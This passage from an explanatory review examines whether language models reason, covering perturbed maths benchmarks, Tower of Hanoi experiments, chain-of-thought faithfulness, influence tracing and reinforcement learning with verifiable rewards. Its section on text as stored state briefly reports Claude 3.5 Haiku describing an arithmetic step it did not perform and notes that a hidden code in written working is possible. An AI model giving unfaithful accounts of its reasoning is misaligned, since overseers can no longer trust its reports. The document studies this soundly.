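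Scores varied from set to set. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points for Google's open model Gemma2-9B and by about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range, as would be expected if the models had seen those questions before. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

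The variation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, whatever the names and numbers. Its scores on sets of 100 questions will have a standard deviation of four points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart by chance. A model with an exact procedure would score 100 every time, so the results show that these models lacked one, but not that the particular names and numbers caused the variation.

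The drop in performance from the original questions to the new versions is a better test. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated this comparison on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight, though chance alone would produce about one. But the new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the original paper claimed, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

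The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2 did just as well on the new versions when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with large numbers. Gemma-2b did as well when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion weights, and none was recent.

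Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. In one, a call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The hardest also takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell faster with each added clause. But a longer problem has more steps that can go wrong, so this result alone does not show whether the model uses a heuristic or carries out a procedure unreliably.

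### Irrelevant information

The most striking failures came from adding a statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both Llama3-8B and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Across a set of such problems, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, did markedly worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried putting eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra statement, in the prompt, but this did not help most of the models they tested.

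This looks like a heuristic. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model that turns each number into an operation will usually be right. The heuristic is grade 2 on the scale from stored answers to general procedures. Children who have learned to expect every number to matter might make the same mistake, but the experiment did not test children.

Later models are much less easily distracted, at least the best of them. *QMFOL* (2026) tests deduction from rules about the properties of things, with up to 20 irrelevant rules added, which is close to adding "if u then v" to the puzzle about t. The percentages of right answers, on 576 problems of each kind, were:

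| Model | No irrelevant rules | 20 irrelevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 54.7 |

The two rows for GPT-5.4 suggest that written working protects against distraction, as well as making the model more accurate to begin with. But it does not protect every model. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used mathematics problems in Bangla, reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points with irrelevant details added, compared with up to 41 points for ordinary models. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), also in Bangla, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy with two added details, though on only 60 problems. Longer working could also give a model more chances to get distracted, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found no sign of this in o3,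 o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 on school problems with irrelevant text.

Changing the form of a problem gives similar results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) made 13 kinds of changes to the text of problems from a mathematics competition. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about half for two open models. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mostly because the model refused to answer, so most of that drop doesn't measure its ability to solve the problems.

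Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem therefore exposed a heuristic in the models of 2024 and still does in many smaller ones, but the test no longer supports a conclusion about language models in general. The best models' success on it is limited evidence that they reason, because it rules out only one kind of heuristic and developers have had years to train models on such problems.

### Puzzles that grow

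Apple researchers, several of whom had worked on GSM-Symbolic, next tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
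- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row change places by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. They can only move forwards, and the shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order by moving only the top block of a stack.

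A simulator checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, the experimenters compared a reasoning version with an ordinary one. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles and wrote less, while the reasoning versions did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero.

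Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but shortly before their accuracy collapsed they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. On small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution early in its chain of thought and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles it found the solution late, after several wrong attempts, and on large ones it never found it.

The experimenters then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi it was the standard recursive one:

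1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto it, again using this procedure.

The models no longer had to discover a method, yet their accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded from this that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

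They also recorded where each solution first went wrong. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it failed before the 50th move. It nearly always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves. It could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically went wrong around the fourth.

### Output limits and unsolvable crossings

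Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month that these failures came from the design of the experiment. One of his objections was clearly right. The experiment included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and scored every model as failing them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a revised version, but their main result did not change because the models were already failing at three pairs, a solvable case.

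His objection about output limits is weaker. Listing a move takes about ten tokens, so 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. But the models collapsed at around eight disks, where a solution has 255 moves and takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut long lists short to save space, quoting one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures with larger stacks and some of the decline in how much the models wrote. It doesn't explain why, with eight disks, they typically made a wrong move after about 40 moves.

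Random sampling does not explain the collapse either. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when the experimenters made it always choose the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it still succeeded in 18% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm conclusion. So these models could produce the algorithm even though they could not reliably carry out its steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that programs for this puzzle are widely available online and that copying one requires no understanding. The reply is fair, but it also undermines their use of the Tower of Hanoi to test whether models can find a method.

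The models had to keep track of the disks themselves, and that might have been the difficulty. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a program hold the disks, block illegal moves and report the new position after each move, so the model chose only the next move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both in their non-reasoning versions, collapsed with even fewer disks than before. They looped, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the moves they had made from there. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, but output limits and forgetting where the disks are do not easily explain the looping.

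### Failing to carry out a known algorithm

Some critics rejected the premise of the Apple experiment. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, thezvi objected to treating a failure to write out every step as an inability to reason. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* reports a similar objection from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who thinks the puzzles call for "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the kind of reasoning used in mathematics.

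People who know long multiplication can also get the product of two 20-digit numbers wrong, and few people could write out the 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a slip. We still say they know the method if they get short problems right and fail on long ones only because of occasional slips. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's distinction between a rule and errors in performing it applies here, but we need separate evidence that a model has the rule.

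A steady rate of slips would be one such piece of evidence. The chance of at least one slip grows with the length of the solution, as in LeCun's argument about long answers. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would correctly finish the 31 moves for a five-disk Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. Its performance would seem to collapse even though its method had not changed.

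The Apple results do not quite fit this pattern. A first mistake after about 40 moves means an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would fail more than half of its attempts at five disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never failed at that size. So the error rate must have risen with the number of disks, even though the rule for choosing a move is the same at every size. A solution for five disks is also short and common enough on the web for a model to have memorised it.

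Later experiments separated the effect of the rule from the effect of the task's length. Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, so no planning was necessary. Models that were perfect on single steps still failed over many steps, partly because they were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in one answer. Loops like those in the Tower of Hanoi may have a related cause, since the models there could see all their earlier moves.

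Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further with a system built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system started a new model call for every move, gave it the current position and a simple rule, discarded badly formatted answers, and repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead in a vote. The model did not achieve this alone, since a program written by people ran the loop, but the moves came from the model. It could apply the rule to any position it was given, but not reliably enough to do so a million times in a single text.

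The form of the instructions also matters. In 2022 Hattie Zhou and colleagues taught a language model to add by putting a few fully worked sums in the prompt, with every digit and carry written out. The examples had answers of at most five digits, but the model could reliably add numbers with up to 19 digits. It made about a ninth as many errors on addition as with the best earlier prompts, and about a tenth as many on parity. So supplying an algorithm in the prompt can greatly reduce errors, even for a model not trained in long reasoning.

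Several differences could explain why it did not help in the Apple experiment. A nineteen-digit problem takes far fewer steps than a 255-move one. Zhou's prompts also demonstrated each step, while the Apple prompts gave only general instructions. To follow the recursive procedure for eight disks, a model has to keep track of its place in up to eight unfinished calls. A simpler rule is to move the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction on every other move, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a rule of this kind.

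The algorithm for Checker Jumping was even less helpful. It tries every possible move at each position and goes back when it gets stuck. Following it step by step can take many more steps than the solution contains, so a model that ignored it may have been no worse off. The claim that the models only had to execute prescribed steps is therefore too strong for this puzzle.

Failure over hundreds of moves, then, shows that a model carries out a procedure unreliably, but not that it cannot reason. The failure on River Crossing is more serious, because slips alone should not ruin nearly every attempt at a task that takes only 11 moves.

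### Approximate retrieval

Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models fail at River Crossing because the web has few examples with three or more pairs. This fits the view of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had argued for some years that language models do approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model produces something that resembles its training data, with no guarantee that it is correct. He therefore recommends pairing models with external checkers.

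His group tested this with a disguised version of Blocks World. They replaced the words for the blocks and the moves with unrelated ones and explained the rules in the new words. The logic stayed the same, so the change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved about a third of the normal problems but almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024 o1-preview solved nearly all the normal problems and about half of the disguised ones.

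GPT-4's result is good evidence that it relied on familiar wording. Approximate retrieval explains o1-preview's result less well, because the disguised problems resemble familiar ones only in their logical structure. To retrieve something useful, the model would have to recognise that structure and put the new words in the right places. That is close to applying a general rule to new content, as the attention heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B do on a small scale. Approximate retrieval therefore either includes this process, and so no longer excludes reasoning, or fails to account for half of o1-preview's answers.

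Models do better on familiar puzzles, but we should expect this whether they learn procedures or memorise answers, because training needs examples for both and should work better where examples are plentiful. The two explanations predict different results when a puzzle's surface details change but its structure does not. On such puzzles, newer models fit Kambhampati's prediction less well than older ones did, but they are still less consistent than a program.

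### Changing the working

A reasoning model might be following its written steps as a procedure, or the steps might only be text that tends to come before right answers. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought and had it continue from there. On some tasks its answer usually changed to follow the altered text, but on others the model seemed to have reached its answer without using the text much.

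More recent models often recover from such changes. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), deleting steps from worked solutions or adding unnecessary ones changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash by at most one percentage point. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, lost four points when steps were added. In one example with a planted mistake, Gemini 3 Flash still reached the right answer but never mentioned the error. These models were already right about 98% of the time, so they may have been able to solve the problems without any written steps. The test would be more informative on problems that they can solve only with written steps.

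Kaya Stechly and others in Kambhampati's group tested the role of the text more directly by controlling it from the start. They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using A*, a standard search algorithm, to produce the working:

1. Start with a list that contains only the starting square.
2. Take the square on the list with the lowest total of steps travelled so far and estimated steps remaining.
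3. If it is the goal, stop. Otherwise, add its open neighbours to the list and return to step 2.

Each training example contained a maze, a record of this search and the resulting path. Because the record had a fixed format, a program could check whether the network's own records were valid searches. Networks trained this way found far more paths than networks trained on mazes and paths alone. But they sometimes wrote an invalid search and then a correct path.

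The experimenters then gave each maze in the training data the A* search record of a different maze. Networks trained on these mismatched records solved about as many mazes as the others, and did better on some mazes of a kind not in the training data. Carrying out A* in writing cannot explain their performance, because the searches they wrote were not searches of the mazes they were given.

One explanation is that the extra tokens gave the network more computation, regardless of their content. Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman (2024) tested this by training small transformers to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to a multiple of ten. When the networks wrote only filler tokens (a row of dots) before answering, they solved problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately.

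This works because each dot gives the network another position at which to compute. Different positions can check different combinations, and the last position gathers the results. But a dot carries no information from one step to the next, so filler helps only with work that the network can do in parallel, and it does not take a transformer beyond the limit on a single forward pass. Forward chaining through a long list of rules can't be split up this way, because the model has to know r before it can derive s. The networks also needed special training examples to learn to use the dots, and in Lanham and colleagues' experiments dots did not help an ordinary language model.

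The maze and filler experiments therefore show that written steps can improve a model's answers without the model using what the steps say. But these were small networks trained on artificial data, in some cases data that the experimenters had deliberately made useless. A network trained only on mismatched records is likely to learn to ignore their content, whereas a language model learns from text in which a statement such as "r holds" usually bears on what comes next.

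### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, suggest how the text a model writes can help it reach an answer without describing how it got there. They ask the reader to imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, she can read the board and add one word. She would write whatever she needed to carry on, perhaps in abbreviations, and leave out most of her thinking between words.

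A language model is in a similar position. If M is the model and Sₖ is the text after k steps, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ followed by M(Sₖ)

Each forward pass starts again from the text. Programs usually save some internal vectors to avoid recomputing them, but the model could work these out again from the text. The text is therefore the state of the computation, meaning everything that passes from one step to the next.

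A state need not explain how the system reached it. Levy and colleagues use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can find each number from the earlier ones by multiplying them in pairs and adding the results:

42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1

The program could also get 42 by multiplying the previous number, 14, by 3, the ratio that a known formula gives at this point in the sequence. Both methods write the same list, so we can't tell from the list which one the program used. A program might also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when it reads the number back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which it could use just as well but which would mislead anyone else reading it.

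The account explains how a chain of thought can be both necessary and incomplete. It also fits the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which said it had carried the 1 in an addition when its internal features showed that it had done something else. But Levy and colleagues also treat it as established that the text is not a faithful explanation. The studies they cite show that it is sometimes unfaithful, and the example with ten added shows only that a hidden code is possible. Pre-trained models learn how words are used from human writing, so the words in a chain of thought most likely have their ordinary meaning unless later training favours a different one. Researchers can test whether the meaning has changed by altering one statement and checking whether the later steps change as its ordinary meaning predicts.

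On this view, the visible chain of thought is like the list of known statements in forward chaining, which grows from "p, q" to "p, q, r" and so on. The reasoning algorithm is not the list but the loop that reads it and determines what to add. In a language model, the sampling loop does the repeating, but whatever determines that s comes after r is in the weights. In Carroll's dialogue, Achilles had a similar list in his notebook, but it did not make the Tortoise accept the conclusion.

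Text can hold part of an algorithm, however, if the model follows instructions in it. The sums in Zhou and colleagues' prompts contained a procedure for addition, and the model carried it out on longer numbers. A reasoning model can also write a plan that no programmer supplied, such as listing the facts and then going through the rules until nothing new follows, and then work through it. Carrying out the plan would still depend on the weights, and a model can fail to follow even a correct and complete procedure to the end, as happened when models were given the Tower of Hanoi algorithm.

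## Comparisons of training stages and training data

If a model's weights determine how it gets from one written step to the next, the model must have acquired that ability during training, perhaps in pre-training or in the reinforcement learning that follows. People may also have supplied it indirectly, through the examples they chose and how they scored the model's answers.

### Tracing answers back to documents

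The most direct way to find out what a document taught a model would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers. This would cost far too much for a large model, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document d on an answer ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

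Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L(d) is the loss on the document, and ∇ gives the rate at which each of these changes with each weight. H describes how the total training loss curves around the trained weights. Roughly, a document has a positive influence if changing the weights to predict it better also makes the answer more probable. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much the rest of the training data constrains the weights. A score of 1 means the document multiplies the answer's probability by about 2.7. H has an entry for every pair of weights, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate it, and they left out the weights used in attention.

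"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" studies two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights and the same pre-training data. For each model, it ranks five million passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involve finding the slope of a line through two points, solving simple equations, or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

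For 55% of the factual questions, the smaller model's 500 most influential passages included one that contained the answer. The same was true for 30% of the larger model's factual questions, which were harder. Answers to reasoning questions appeared in the top 500 only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain answers to reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but in passages that ranked lower.

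The influential passages for reasoning questions often showed a method for solving the problem. For example, the slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Passages that gave this formula or computed it in code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. This pattern mostly disappeared for questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, though some of it seemed to come from the layout of the steps.

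These results are evidence that the models were not retrieving stored answers, at least for simple mathematics that they already did well. They do not show that the models learned a procedure that works on every problem, because a passage about slopes could also teach a heuristic. The sample was only a small part of the pre-training text, and the rest may contain more influential passages with the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the top passages were so clearly relevant. They did not trace the influence of examples from later training, which also shaped the models that wrote the answers.

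Code was more common among the influential passages than in the training data as a whole. One influential passage was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line. To test whether exposure to procedures helps, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract procedural data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. This improved the later training in several of these areas, which suggests that a model can learn something about carrying out procedures separately from learning facts.

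### Reasoning paths in base models

If pre-training teaches a model to reason, the base model should be able to reason without further training. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM-2 Large. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, often produced an answer with no working. Wang and Zhou instead started the answer with the second most probable token, or the third, and so on, and then continued greedily. Many of these alternatives contained worked solutions, although the prompt did not ask for them. The model's confidence in its final answer also tended to be higher after such working, so they used that confidence to choose among the alternatives. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) reports that this method raised accuracy on the GSM8K school problems from 34.8% to 63.2%.

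Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, applied the same idea to whole answers. They sampled answers in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability a base model gives to answer x and α is greater than one. This can favor a different opening from the one greedy decoding would pick. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and only one continuation, while another has a probability of 60% split evenly among three continuations. Greedy decoding picks the second opening. With α = 2, the first gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first is more likely. The sampling program repeatedly rewrites the answer from a random point, then keeps or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities. In Karan and Du's tests, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and sometimes beat it on programming,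 without changing the model's parameters.

The method has done less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three base models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning. On harder problems from AIME, an American competition, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, and more of the answers stopped before reaching a result. The tests limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, so a higher limit might help.

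Comparisons with base models have also become harder to interpret, because developers now sometimes train base models on reasoning data. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of a base model after a "reasoning stage". If such a model writes worked solutions, it may have learned to do so from the reasoning data rather than from ordinary text, but it still had the ability before reinforcement learning.

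### Rewards that prescribe no method

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first giving the model worked solutions to imitate. The reward was for a correct final answer and for marking where the working ended and the answer began, not for the steps in between. Researchers call reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR).

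Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used the same kind of reward on a base model with a trillion weights:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 1 if the format is correct

The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training program scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four have the right answer. The average reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the four right attempts score +1.73 and become more probable, while the others score −0.58 and become less probable. If all 16 have the right format but the wrong answer, they all score zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem about finding the answer.

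After the first stage of this training, the model solved 84.2% of the problems in the 2026 AIME. It had begun to number its steps and check its results, although it was not specifically rewarded for either. A smaller model with 104 billion weights did this only after the researchers added a reward for it. The larger model also wrote remarks such as "brain fart" when it noticed a mistake. Tang and colleagues suggest that these remarks come from internet forums in the pre-training text, which is plausible, since the reward would not favour them. The habit of checking may have the same origin.

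### One attempt or hundreds

Reinforcement learning might have taught these models something new, or it might have made them more likely to write solutions that they could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell the difference by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it is

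1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Pass@k after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about nine points at k = 128. A base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made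 models more efficient at finding solutions but gave them no fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because each answer has to pass a series of tests.

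So the base models could sometimes reach these answers by reasoning. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if one attempt among hundreds is right, and the model might be unable to identify that attempt. A base model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has the steps it needs but does not reliably combine them. Raising the success rate from 2% to 80% matters on the scale from stored answers to general procedures, even if no single solution is new, because an algorithm has to be right throughout its task.

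### Learning when to take a step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, proposed that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. They tested this by trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model:

1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier point.
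2. For each kind, they found a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step when they added it to the base model's internal state.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's internal state to choose a kind of step and added its vector to the base model.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the intervention recovered on average about 76% of the improvement over the base model, though the researchers intervened at only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In the largest pair, the base model solved 69.5% of the GSM8K problems, the reasoning model 97.2% and the combination of the two 95.5%. Choosing the kind of step at random improved results much less, so the benefit depended on the direction in which the researchers pushed the model.

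The method recovered only 11% for models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches new kinds of steps, but they acknowledge that their search for vectors may have worked badly on these models. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

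However, the researchers chose the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's tokens, so the vectors may contain some of what reinforcement learning taught the model about how to carry out a step. This possibility weakens the case that the training taught the model when to use a step rather than how to carry it out. The combination also recovered only about half to 60% of the improvement on harder problems for the two larger models.

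Zhang and colleagues had a base model with 4 billion weights write answers to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. They differed at about 4% of tokens. The base model alone got 10.0% of its attempts right, compared with 18.4% for the combination and 19.3% for the trained model alone.

Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin this way raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This resembles Wang and Zhou's finding that a different first token can lead a model to write out a worked solution. It also matters where a model stops to check its work. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, as if to check, lowered its accuracy to 4.5%.

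Timing is only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues looked at successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the trained model's changes were to ordinary words, and only about 3% were to words such as "Wait" that mark a pause or a second look. Answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so changing 4% of them means about 250 changes per answer, each of which can alter everything the base model writes afterwards.

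### Problems the base model had never solved

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning does extend what a model can do. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that it does so when training runs longer than usual. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of averages. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, including problems from a benchmark not used in training. The model also lost the ability to solve other problems, so its average pass@256 could fall even as it learned to solve new ones. A fall in the average, like the one Yue and colleagues found, is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned nothing new.

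But failing 256 times does not show that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. With more attempts, the base model might have solved some of the newly solved problems.

Tang and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem. The share of problems solved at least once (pass@1024) rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. But they also call the discovered abilities "dormant" in the base model and write that reinforcement learning cannot go beyond what pre-training supplied, so their "discovery" is close to what others mean by bringing out an existing ability.

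The two sides may also have tested models on different kinds of problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning hardly changes a model's internal representations and mostly improves its performance on easy problems. The model can learn hard problems, but it then forgets some easy ones. Pass@k can rise on unfamiliar kinds of problem, where the model forgets little, but on heavily trained kinds the losses hide the gains. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that the training changed a model's outputs but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

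*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving simpler ones. Suppose a solution needs ten independent steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will then complete the whole solution in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete it in about 35%. Training added no new steps, so whether it created an ability or brought out an existing one depends on whether "ability" means completing the whole solution or performing the individual steps.

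This explains much of the disagreement, but there still needs to be a standard for what counts as "new". A program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct proof if given enough attempts. Saying that a base model can already produce a solution therefore means little without saying how likely it is to do so.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and mathematics or programming problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that researchers report which problems the base model could solve but the trained model no longer can, as well as the trained model's final score. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a trained model's pass@k can understate what it has learned. At k = 256, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, but the combination of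 the two solved 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could have been due to chance.

### Design in the data and the reward

People shape every stage of this training, so they might be programming a reasoning algorithm indirectly. They would be doing so if, at any stage, they wrote a procedure and put it into the model for it to execute.

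Training on curated worked solutions comes close to programming a reasoning algorithm, because each solution shows a method being applied. But many procedures can fit the same examples, and the network may learn a different one from the one used to produce them. BERT learned shortcuts from the SimpleLogic problems even though every answer in the training data was logically correct. Some solutions also have no human author. Tang and colleagues trained their smaller model on solutions generated by their larger one, which had learned from rewards without imitating human solutions. The smaller model reached 86.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 71.2% from reinforcement learning alone.

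Artificial data can have a more direct connection to a written algorithm. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes procedural data, generated by explicit algorithms, from synthetic data, generated by learned models. With procedural data, a person writes an algorithm and a machine executes it to produce training examples, but the network is trained only on the results. In the experiments on modular addition, the network learned to use angles on a circle, although its training examples came from ordinary arithmetic.

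An automatic checker gives the model even less information about method. Checking that 101 and 103 are factors of 10,403 takes one multiplication, which does not reveal how to find them. For the puzzle about t, a checker might run forward chaining to work out the right answer and compare it with the model's. Training would then involve a programmed reasoning algorithm, but the model would receive only a score for each attempt, and the checker would not be needed after training. In Tang and colleagues' later stages, part of the checker was a second language model that compared each answer with the correct one, because fixed rules could not recognise every valid form of an answer.

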